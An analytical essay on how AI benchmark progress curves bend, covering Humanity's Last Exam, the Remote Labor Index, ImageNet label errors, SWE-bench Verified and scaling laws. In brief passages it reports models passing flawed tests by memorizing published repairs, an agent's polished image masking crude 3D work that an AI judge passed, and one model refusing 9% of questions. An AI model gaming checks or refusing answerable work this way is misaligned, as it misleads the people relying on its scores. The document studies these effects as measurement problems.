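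The rise was uneven. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools, according to figures relayed by Vellum, a software company. That was just 0.3 points above Anthropic's best score with tools five months earlier, and an observer could easily have concluded that the curve had reached its upper bend. Over the next two months, Anthropic's best score with tools rose by 9.2 points.

Small differences in scores on this test also depend on who measures them. Anthropic's result for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, was 57.8% without tools. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports an independent test in which the model scored 53%, partly because it refused to answer 9% of the questions. That gap of almost five points is larger than the 4.1-point rise in Anthropic's best score without tools between April and September. Neither problem casts doubt on the overall rise from 8%, but a curve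 that mixes sources can easily show a small false bend.

The low starting point was partly deliberate. Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on the leading models of the time and rejected those the models could answer. This removed the easy questions that would otherwise have produced a gradual start.

In Esposito and Zhang's simple model (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026), a question helps to tell AI models apart only if its difficulty is close to the ability of the best ones. All models get the same result on questions that are much easier or much harder. The steepness of a benchmark record therefore depends partly on the test. The same steady growth in ability produces a steep rise if the questions are all about equally hard, and a longer, gentler one if they range from very easy to very hard.

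The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance work instead of exam questions. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects in 23 fields, such as architecture and video animation, and professionals spent more than 6,000 hours completing them. The score is the share of projects on which an agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%, according to Scale Labs' accompanying summary, *Remote Labor Index*.

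| Date | Best score (%) | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Early 2026 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8 | 38 |
| November 2026 | 41.3 | 99 |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the first three scores, and Anthropic reports the last one, for Fable 5.2. With 240 projects, chance could shift the latest score by about six points either way, which is too little to explain the increase. Unlike the record for Humanity's Last Exam, this one has only sped up so far. Rescaled from 0 to 1 using Ott and colleagues' method, it would look like a flat stretch followed by a jump.

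Better models and changes to the test setup both contributed to the rise from 4.2% to 15.8%. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents stronger supporting software, including the ability to click and type in graphical programs. Each agent could spend up to 24 hours on a project, and a separate "critic" agent reviewed its work and sent it back for improvement. The default budget was $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150 because it cost more to run. The Center did not measure how much these changes contributed. The rise probably overstates how fast models are improving, though that hardly matters to someone deciding whether AI can do freelance work.

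A change in scoring could have distorted the record much more. People grade the projects, which is slow and expensive, so the Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the human graders on earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of the time. On two newer models, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human graders passed only 6.3% and 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a grader had to open the 3D file to notice that the 3D model itself was crude. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but if the Center had replaced its human graders with it in mid-2026, the curve would have contained a large jump caused by the change in grading.

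### Gains that disappeared when researchers checked

Even a correctly measured score can mislead people about why it rose. A paper that introduces a new method usually compares it with an older one, called the baseline. If researchers tune the new method carefully and the baseline carelessly, the new method will look better than it is. Several groups have rerun or collected such comparisons, and in many cases most of the reported progress disappeared.

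*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected results on document retrieval, the task of finding relevant documents for a search query. The results came from papers at two major conferences between 1998 and 2008 that used standard test collections. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little sign that retrieval had improved over the decade. The baselines the papers compared against were often worse than the median system from the original competitions, and only a handful of experiments beat the best original system.

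This happened because each paper measured its gain from its own baseline. If ten papers each report a 5% improvement, a reader who assumes the gains compound will calculate a total of 63%. If every paper started from the same weak baseline, the true total might be 5%, or zero compared with the best existing system. Plotting the frontier score over time would have shown that it was flat for the decade.

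Retrieval had not reached its ceiling during that flat decade. In 2019, Yang, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise on one of the test collections and found that the best published results were still about ten years old. Despite much excitement, neural networks had not beaten them. Later that year, systems based on BERT, a language model from Google, did. Jimmy Lin, a co-author of the sceptical study and one of the best-known critics of neural retrieval, published a retraction of that scepticism called *The Neural Hype, Justified!* The critics had been right that the earlier gains were mostly illusory, but this was of little use in predicting later progress.

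In metric learning, the frontier score rose, but papers credited the wrong methods. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a user can search for pictures that resemble a given one. Papers from the late 2010s claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested old and new methods with the same network and the same amount of tuning, and found that the improvements were "marginal at best". Many papers had combined a new training objective with a newer or larger network and then credited the objective. Some had also used the test data to choose their settings.

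For a laboratory choosing what to work on, this error is worse than the one in retrieval. The benchmark's progress curve showed a real gain in systems' accuracy. But the curve for the research direction "better training objectives for metric learning" was almost flat, and the leaderboard didn't show this.

Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, had a similar problem. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older techniques could often beat six of those.

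A more recent case concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW is the usual choice for language models, but papers have claimed that newer optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen, David Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned and compared ten optimizers. They found that tuning just the learning rate better could make a commonly used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast, a gain as large as the biggest one claimed for the newer optimizers.

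In the re-test, the best new optimizers still beat a well-tuned AdamW, but their advantage shrank as models grew. They reached the same result about 1.4 times as fast on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. This showed that an experiment on a small model can greatly overstate the benefit for a large one. Even the largest models in the study were far smaller than those that leading laboratories train.

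People tend to recheck a field when they already suspect that something is wrong, so we can't use these re-tests to estimate what share of all published gains in AI research would disappear. The re-tests do show that the problem has occurred in several unrelated fields and can last for a decade.

There is more encouraging evidence that current language models' high scores don't depend on the exact wording of a test. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets and presented every question in 24 ways, for example by rephrasing it or adding random characters. They counted how often a model gave the same answer all 24 times. On a dataset of film reviews, where the models scored 95% to 97%, they were fully consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. If their mistakes had been random,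 that figure would have been between 33% and 54%. Across all models and datasets, differences in performance accounted for 92% of the variation in consistency.

A high score on an old, nearly solved benchmark therefore usually reflects an ability that holds up when the questions change slightly. But a model can be consistently wrong, and it may still give a memorised answer when a question is rephrased. The experiment also left out closed models such as Claude and GPT, and it cannot detect the fault that Musgrave and colleagues found, where a paper may report a reliable score but attribute it to the wrong cause.

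That fault would carry over into a learned judge trained on published comparisons, such as the one Wen, Si and colleagues built. When a paper's baseline was badly tuned, the label would favor the new idea because of the poor tuning. A judge trained on enough such labels could become better at predicting which idea a paper will report as the winner than at predicting which would win a fair comparison. Rerunning a few hundred pairs of ideas with equal tuning would be enough to measure the difference.

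## ImageNet and how a test's own limits bend the curve

If a test has errors in its answer key or too few difficult questions, its progress curve will bend even while methods keep improving. Careful tuning makes a comparison between two methods fair, but it cannot fix these flaws in the test. ImageNet is the best example because researchers have scored models on it since 2010 and have checked its labels several times.

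### The ImageNet record

From 2010 to 2017, teams in the yearly ImageNet challenge trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then used the programs to name the objects in new ones. Each photograph had one official label from 1,000 categories, and a program could make five guesses per photograph. Its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the winners up to 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) charts the whole series.

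| Year | Winning top-5 error (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gain in accuracy (points) | Error divided by previous year's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | 71.8 | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 74.2 | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 83.6 | 9.4 | 0.64 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 88.3 | 4.7 | 0.71 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 93.3 | 5.0 | 0.57 |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 96.4 | 3.1 | 0.53 |
| 2016 | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 2017 | 2.3 | 97.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

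Error is 100% minus accuracy, so the two curves flatten at the same time. The largest gain came in 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. From 2016 on, yearly gains were below one percentage point. Someone looking only at accuracy would put the inflection point in 2012.

The ratio of each year's winning error to the previous year's puts the slowdown later, with progress still speeding up in 2015 and slowing only in 2016. The 2015 winner removed 47% of the error that the 2014 winner had left, the biggest proportional cut of any year, although accuracy rose by only 3.1 points.

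Chance cannot explain the slowdown, because the test had 100,000 photographs and luck could shift an error near 3% by only about 0.1 points either way. Teams did not lose interest either, at least at first, since Park and colleagues count 172 entries in 2016, more than in any other year. The early ratios are less trustworthy because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. They kept the data fixed after that.

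The ImageNet curve passed human performance, which people often treat as a natural ceiling. Russakovsky and colleagues had one person practise on 500 photographs and then label 1,500 more, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. The winning error passed that figure when it fell from 6.7% to 3.6%, the steepest proportional fall in the record. About 37% of the human mistakes came from failing to tell similar animals apart, in a set with more than 120 breeds of dog, and 24% came from forgetting that a category existed, so many of the mistakes had little to do with eyesight. A second person, who practised on only 100 photographs, had an error of 12.0%.

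The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes its job as "essentially done". Researchers kept using ImageNet with a stricter measure, top-1 accuracy, which counts only the program's single best guess. In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), a large network built by the 2017 winners reached 81.3% on a standard version of this test. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a community leaderboard, lists models at 88.4% in November 2019, 90.2% in March 2020 and 91.0% in May 2022. The last of these, Google's CoCa, still ranked first in May 2026 on another tracker, CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026).

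The one higher claim is 92.4%, for a 2023 model called OmniVec. Its successor, OmniVec2, scored only 89.3%, so I would not rely much on the higher figure.

Top-1 accuracy has flattened on the proportional scale too. Between March 2020 and May 2022 the error fell from 9.8% to 9.0%, a drop of about 4% of the remaining error a year. Progress was this slow even though the leaders trained on enormous outside datasets, whereas the competition's early entrants could use only the images provided.

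### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some of the remaining error comes from the test itself. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet categories, but only one counts as correct. Some categories overlap, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop", and some labels are wrong.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong have grown. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 mistakes in 1,500 test images, or 0.3%. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag images whose labels conflicted with a trained model's confident predictions, then asked five paid workers to judge each one. They confirmed 2,916 errors among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the set on which researchers usually report top-1 accuracy. That is about 6%, which is a lower bound because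 nobody checked the images the algorithm didn't flag.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) went further. Trained annotators relabeled every validation image in 625 of the 1,000 categories, leaving out most of the hard-to-identify wildlife, and could give an image several labels or none. About 38% of images showed objects from more than one category, and for about 14%, the original label was not among the correct ones. Much of the rise from 0.3% to 14% probably comes from stricter checking, since an annotator who has to list every object will catch mistakes that a quick look would miss.

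Let $w$ be the share of images with a wrong label, $a$ the model's accuracy on the other images, and $r$ the rate at which it repeats a wrong label. Its measured accuracy is then

$$A = (1 - w)\,a + w\,r$$

A model that always names the right object has $a = 1$ and $r = 0$, so it scores $1 - w$, or 86% when 14% of labels are wrong. Yet EVA-02, the best model that Kisel and colleagues tested, scored 90.1% on the original labels, about four points higher.

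A model can match wrong labels in the validation set by learning the labellers' mistakes from the training set. People labelled both sets in the same way, so the model can learn which of two objects they tended to pick, or which breed they tended to confuse with another. An estimate from the published figures is that EVA-02 repeated the mistake on roughly 60% of the images whose original label was wrong but for which the annotators found a correct one. Those images made up 9.5% of the total, and on 5.8% of all images EVA-02 matched the original label and was wrong by the new ones.

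OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model not trained specifically for ImageNet, repeated it on only about 38%. GPT-4o gained 6 points from the new labels while EVA-02 gained nothing overall, which cut EVA-02's lead from 13.7 points to 7.7. EVA-02 scored 96.4% on images with a single object and a correct original label.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) had already found signs of this. The team had models propose labels for the validation images and asked people to judge which were right. The original labels agreed with the new ones only about 90% of the time, slightly less often than the best models of 2020 did. Gains on the new labels were also smaller than gains on the old ones, particularly among the strongest models. Some of the late progress on ImageNet therefore came from models getting better at predicting what the original labellers would choose.

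Wrong labels also distort the ratio of each year's error to the previous year's. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong, that a model repeats half of those mistakes, and that better methods halve the true error every year, from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%. The measured error falls from 12.2% to 8.6%, 6.8% and 5.9%. Its yearly ratios are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.87, although the true ratio is always 0.50. A real slowdown in progress could produce the same drift towards 1, so the only way to tell which is happening is to look at the images.

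In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) studied a subset of images with several accepted labels each, on which the best models score about 97%. They reviewed by hand every answer from a few top models that was still marked wrong. Nearly half were correct, but about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, and Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 of the worst into a separate test. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, also found that the best models score above 95% on improved labels. Vision models had therefore come much closer to solving the task than 91% suggests.

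### Programs that are right and still fail

Programming benchmarks can have the same defect. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and its answer counts if it passes the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own repair. A correct repair can fail because some tests are too narrow, such as those that require a function name the bug report never mentions, and others check for features that nobody asked for.

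"Verified" refers to an attempt to remove such tasks. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500 that seemed sound. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later estimated that 5% to 10% of these were still faulty. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions.

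That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the ceiling would be about 84%, and the slowdown just below it would look like typical saturation.

But in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, above that ceiling. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed around 50 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed the conventions of well-known projects or memorized the published repairs. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark partly because it found that the leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory.

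This matches the EVA-02 result. A faulty answer key sets a soft ceiling on scores, which models can pass by learning what the key contains. A curve that bends near 84% may therefore start rising again even if models haven't improved at the ability the test was meant to measure.

### How steady improvement produces an S

A test with a perfect answer key would still bend the curve, because its questions differ in difficulty. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues showed how much difficulty matters. They followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new photographs for the same 1,000 categories, and existing models' top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on these than on the original test set.

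The models kept almost the same order on the new images, and each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had spent years adjusting their models to one set of images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they did not. This is good evidence that gains on ImageNet reflect progress in classifying images generally, an inference that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines.

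Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In another version of their test, which used only images whose labels nearly all annotators agreed on, accuracy was a little higher than on the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical error in how Recht's team had matched the new set to the old one for difficulty. Correcting for it left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. A small change in image difficulty can therefore move a score by more than top-1 accuracy rose between 2017 and 2020.

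Now suppose that every question has a difficulty, and that a model answers it correctly if the model's ability $\theta$ exceeds that difficulty. The score is then the share of questions easier than $\theta$. If difficulties follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

$$S(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

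where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Let ability start two standard deviations below the average question and rise by half a standard deviation every year.

| Year | Ability (standard deviations from the average question) | Score (%) | Gain over the previous year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 2 | – |
| 1 | −1.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 31 | 15 |
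| 4 | 0.0 | 50 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 69 | 19 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 84 | 15 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 93 | 9 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 98 | 4 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.) The score traces an S although ability never speeds up or slows down. The slope explains why:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = f(\theta)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here $f(\theta)$ is the density of questions whose difficulty is close to the model's current ability. Most questions are of medium difficulty, so a model gains many correct answers each year in the middle of the curve and few at either end. A flat top means that the test has few questions left near the models' current ability, but it doesn't show whether the models are still improving.

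Other distributions of difficulty give other shapes. If difficulties are spread evenly over a range, the score rises in a straight line and stops abruptly at the top. A test can also have few questions of medium difficulty. Suppose half the questions have an average difficulty of −1 and the other half an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each half. As ability rises from 0 to 1, which takes two years at the same steady pace, the score rises only from 49% to 51%. Progress would seem to have stalled, and the sudden rise that follows would look like a breakthrough.

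The derivation shows that steady gains in ability can produce an S-curve, but not that any particular S-curve arose this way. A real burst of progress on a test whose questions are spread evenly in difficulty could produce the same curve. Telling the two apart requires information about the questions that doesn't come from the curve, such as how long people take to answer them.

### Scales that do not run out

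The simplest way to avoid the bend that percentages can put in the curve is to plot the ratio of errors. This treats a fall in error from 10% to 5% as equal to a fall from 2% to 1%, so it still works near the top of a test if the answer key has no mistakes. If the key does have mistakes, researchers have to subtract the irreducible error first, and the result depends heavily on how much they subtract.

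ImageNet's top-1 error fell from 9.8% to 9.0% between 2020 and 2022. If all of the original error was reducible, researchers removed 8% of it. If problems with the labels caused 5 percentage points of the error, researchers removed 17% of the reducible part. If label problems caused 8 points, researchers removed 44%, which is healthy progress. Relabelling studies make it very unlikely that the labels caused none of the error, but they don't establish how much, partly because models get some answers marked correct by repeating the labels' mistakes.

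A second remedy is log-odds, the logarithm of correct answers divided by wrong ones:

$$\ln\frac{S}{1 - S}$$

The log-odds scale turns a logistic curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100% into a straight line, and it stretches both ends equally. On this scale, the ImageNet winners rose from 0.93 in 2010 to 3.77 in 2017. They gained about 0.56 a year from 2011 to 2015 and about 0.24 a year after that. The slowdown of 2016 and 2017 therefore appears on every scale tried here, while the one from 2013 to 2015 appears only in percentages.

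Neither remedy helps once a test has nothing left to ask. A third approach is to place many tests on one scale of ability, so that a harder test takes over when an easier one fills up. Epoch AI's index does this with the method of Ho and colleagues, whose formula is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is large when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The tests have to overlap. If no model had taken both an old test and a new one, nothing would show how far apart they are.

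Benchmark results can't determine which scale for ability is correct. If we replace the steady ability $\theta$ from the table above with $\varphi = e^{\theta}$, every predicted score stays the same, because we can recover $\theta$ from $\varphi$. But $\theta$ rises in a straight line, while $\varphi$ grows by 65% a year. An analyst using $\theta$ will report steady progress and one using $\varphi$ will report exponential progress, and no benchmark result can show that either is wrong.

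Epoch AI's index avoids this problem only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, stretched or shifted. The distances between models follow from that assumption. They also depend partly on which tests people build, since new benchmarks are usually aimed just above the best current models. METR's time horizon measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. People understand those units, but a doubling of task length is no more the true unit of ability than a point on Epoch AI's index.

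I think this objection is correct but less damaging than it first seems. It rules out claims such as "AI ability is accelerating" unless the speaker names a scale and justifies the choice, but it doesn't affect how models rank. Suppose last year's best model and this year's both score 99% on one mathematics test, and the new one clearly wins on a harder test. Then the new model is better on any scale, and the first test is too easy to show it. When a curve goes flat, a laboratory often needs to know only whether the models have stopped improving or the test has become too easy.

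### Room above a flat score

Another way to find out whether a high score hides anything is to ask the same questions again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each made of an original and three close variants. Every model tried each question six times, without tools.

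From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues calculated a model's accuracy on a single try and its chance of getting all 16 tries at a family right, with four tries at each of the four variants.

| Model | Right on one try (%) | Right on all 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |

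The average falls from about 97% to 86%. On single tries, the top scores on the leaderboard seem to leave little room for improvement. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues would be about 0.89 for the five best scores on single tries, compared with about 0.48 when all 16 tries have to succeed.

The fall from 97% to 86% is partly arithmetic, and doesn't by itself show anything new about the models, because requiring 16 successes magnifies small error rates, just as log-odds do. If errors were random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra manages 92.4% because it nearly always fails on the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from those it got right only sometimes.

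From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, accuracy on one try rose by one point, from 96.8% to 97.8%, which is within the margin of error, but reliability over 16 tries rose by nine points. A plot of one-try accuracy, the usual score, would look flat even though a user who needs the right answer every time would notice a large improvement.

Bad labels do not seem to explain the remaining failures here. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 audit the failed questions, and it judged only 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly correct, whereas Vasudevan and colleagues found nearly half in their review of ImageNet. An AI's audit is weaker evidence than a review by a panel of people, and one question may be mislabeled. In a family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. That variant had passed a manual check, but this pattern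 is a good reason to check it again.

Kelly and colleagues kept only exam questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores are a poor measure of how often models fail on everyday requests. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, but they had one attempt each rather than 16 in a row, so a score of 86% is not evidence of worse-than-human performance.

Reasoning for longer before answering raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-try score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about what a picture shows. Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models, so most of the remaining room for improvement on this test is where longer reasoning helps least.

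## Power-law scaling and the falling return on each tenfold increase

A progress curve can flatten even if the test has perfect labels and never runs out of hard questions, because each improvement may take more resources than the last. Researchers have measured this increase most carefully for computing power, where one short formula describes it over a huge range of amounts.

### The formula and a worked example

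The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the law as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-b}$$

Here $L$ is the error of a model trained with computing power $C$. The irreducible part, $L_\infty$, remains no matter how much computing power is used. The rest is the reducible error. Its size depends on the constant $A$, and the exponent $b$ determines how fast it falls as $C$ grows. Multiplying $C$ by ten multiplies the reducible error by $10^{-b}$, whatever the starting point.

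Suppose $b = 0.05$. Since $10^{-0.05}$ is about 0.89, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 11% of the reducible error. Halving the error takes $2^{1/b} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computing power.

| Computing power | Reducible error left (%) | Removed by this tenfold increase (points) | Removed per extra unit of computing power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
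| 10 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 | 8.6 | 0.0096 |
| 10,000 | 63.1 | 7.7 | 0.00086 |
| 100,000 | 56.2 | 6.9 | 0.000076 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.1 | 6.1 | 0.0000068 |

The gain from each tenfold increase shrinks slowly from one row to the next, while the gain from each extra unit falls about elevenfold. The gain per extra unit, shown in the last column, is the marginal return, which matters most to whoever pays for the computers.

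### Diminishing returns, ceilings and S-curves

Diminishing returns, a ceiling on progress, and S-shaped progress are separate claims about scaling, though people often treat them as one. A curve can have any of these properties without having all three.

| Progress curve | Do returns diminish? | Is there a ceiling? | Is there an inflection point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | From the start | No | No |
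| Power law with an irreducible part | From the start | Yes | No |
| Straight line that stops at 100% | Only at the end | Yes | No |
| Logistic curve | After the midpoint | Yes | Yes |

The power law has no inflection point because its second derivative, $b(b+1)A\,C^{-b-2}$, is positive for every $C$. The error falls fastest at the beginning and more and more slowly after that. The curve also has no inflection point when plotted against the logarithm of computing power. If progress on a benchmark starts slowly and then speeds up, the cause must be something other than a pure power law, such as a bounded score or a sudden rise in spending.

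A power law can also be nearly flat while still far from its ceiling. In the worked example, half of the reducible error remains after a millionfold increase, so very slow progress doesn't mean little is left to gain.

### How growing budgets hide the slowdown

Laboratories have not held computing power constant. If it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the reducible error shrinks by a factor of $g^{-b}$ each year, which is a steady percentage. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), cites estimates from Epoch AI that training computing power grew fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together these are equivalent to twelvefold growth. With $b = 0.05$, different growth rates give:

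| Yearly growth in computing power | Reducible error removed each year (%) | Years to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 11.7 | 5.6 |
| 4-fold | 6.7 | 10 |
| 2-fold | 3.4 | 20 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.0 | 34 |
| None | 0 | Never |

If yearly growth in computing power drops from fourfold to 1.5-fold, yearly progress falls by more than two thirds, even though the power law and the methods are unchanged. If growth rises, progress speeds up. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that for decades the computing power used by neural networks grew only about as fast as hardware improved. From 2012 to 2019, the computing power used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year, largely because researchers ran more machines for longer. A boom in spending can therefore produce an S-shaped curve when progress is plotted against calendar time, just as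 a boom in experiments can.

### How researchers found the law

In the early 1990s, Corinna Cortes and colleagues used a power law plus a constant to describe how neural networks' error falls with more training data, rather than more computing power. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Joel Hestness and colleagues, was the first broad survey and covered areas such as translation and speech recognition. The measured exponents for training data were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, lower than the 0.5 or 1 that most theories predicted. Real systems therefore needed far more data for each improvement than those theories implied.

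Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made the law famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a language model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Loss fell as a power law over eight orders of magnitude of computing power, with the same exponent as in the worked example, 0.05. They fitted the curve without an irreducible part, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the whole loss by about 11%, not just the reducible part. They noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero, since nobody can predict every next word.

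Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and included the irreducible part:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so on a fixed budget a larger model leaves less compute for data. For a tenfold increase in budget, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same training budget. Some of the poor returns before 2022 therefore came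 from dividing compute badly between model size and data.

Their published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in the paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit has $E = 1.82$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. With the best split between model size and data, the exponent for computing power is

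$$b = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha + \beta} \approx 0.18$$

Each tenfold increase then removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving it takes roughly 50 times the computing power, far less than a million. The corrected formula gives these values:

| Computing power (operations) | Total loss | Reducible loss | Fall in total loss (%) | Fall in reducible loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 0.74 | – | – |
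| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 0.49 | 10 | 34 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.32 | 7 | 34 |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 0.21 | 5 | 34 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.14 | 4 | 34 |

On the same curve, each tenfold increase lowers the total loss by less than the previous one did, but lowers the reducible part of the loss by the same proportion.

### How well the law predicts larger models

Estimates of the return on each tenfold increase depend on whether the formula includes irreducible error, the part that scaling cannot remove. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the results of six published models and found that leaving out this error changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used small models' scores on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, to predict those of large models. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line cut the average prediction error from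 22% to 6%. However, irreducible error is hard to estimate accurately, including for ImageNet.

Even with an irreducible part, the formula can extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fits their full dataset well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power widens between the models used to fit it and the models whose losses it predicts.

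A carefully controlled series of models can do much better. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, forecast the training of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters. They started from Microsoft's own fitted law for final losses:

$$L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428\left(\frac{C}{10^{22}}\right)^{-0.177}$$

They added the shape of the loss curves from much smaller models in the series and the first three of the large model's 95 recorded checkpoints. The forecast covered a 130-fold range of computing power and came within 0.3% of the final loss. Only about 13% of that loss is reducible under the formula, so the error is about 2% of the reducible part, which is still very small.

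Microsoft's exponent nearly matches the corrected one from 2024, but exponents are not always this close. Bu and colleagues' own series of text models gave 0.091, which means each tenfold increase removes 19% of the reducible loss instead of a third. The projects differ in their data, training recipes and estimates of the irreducible loss, so an exponent from one needs checking before it is used for another.

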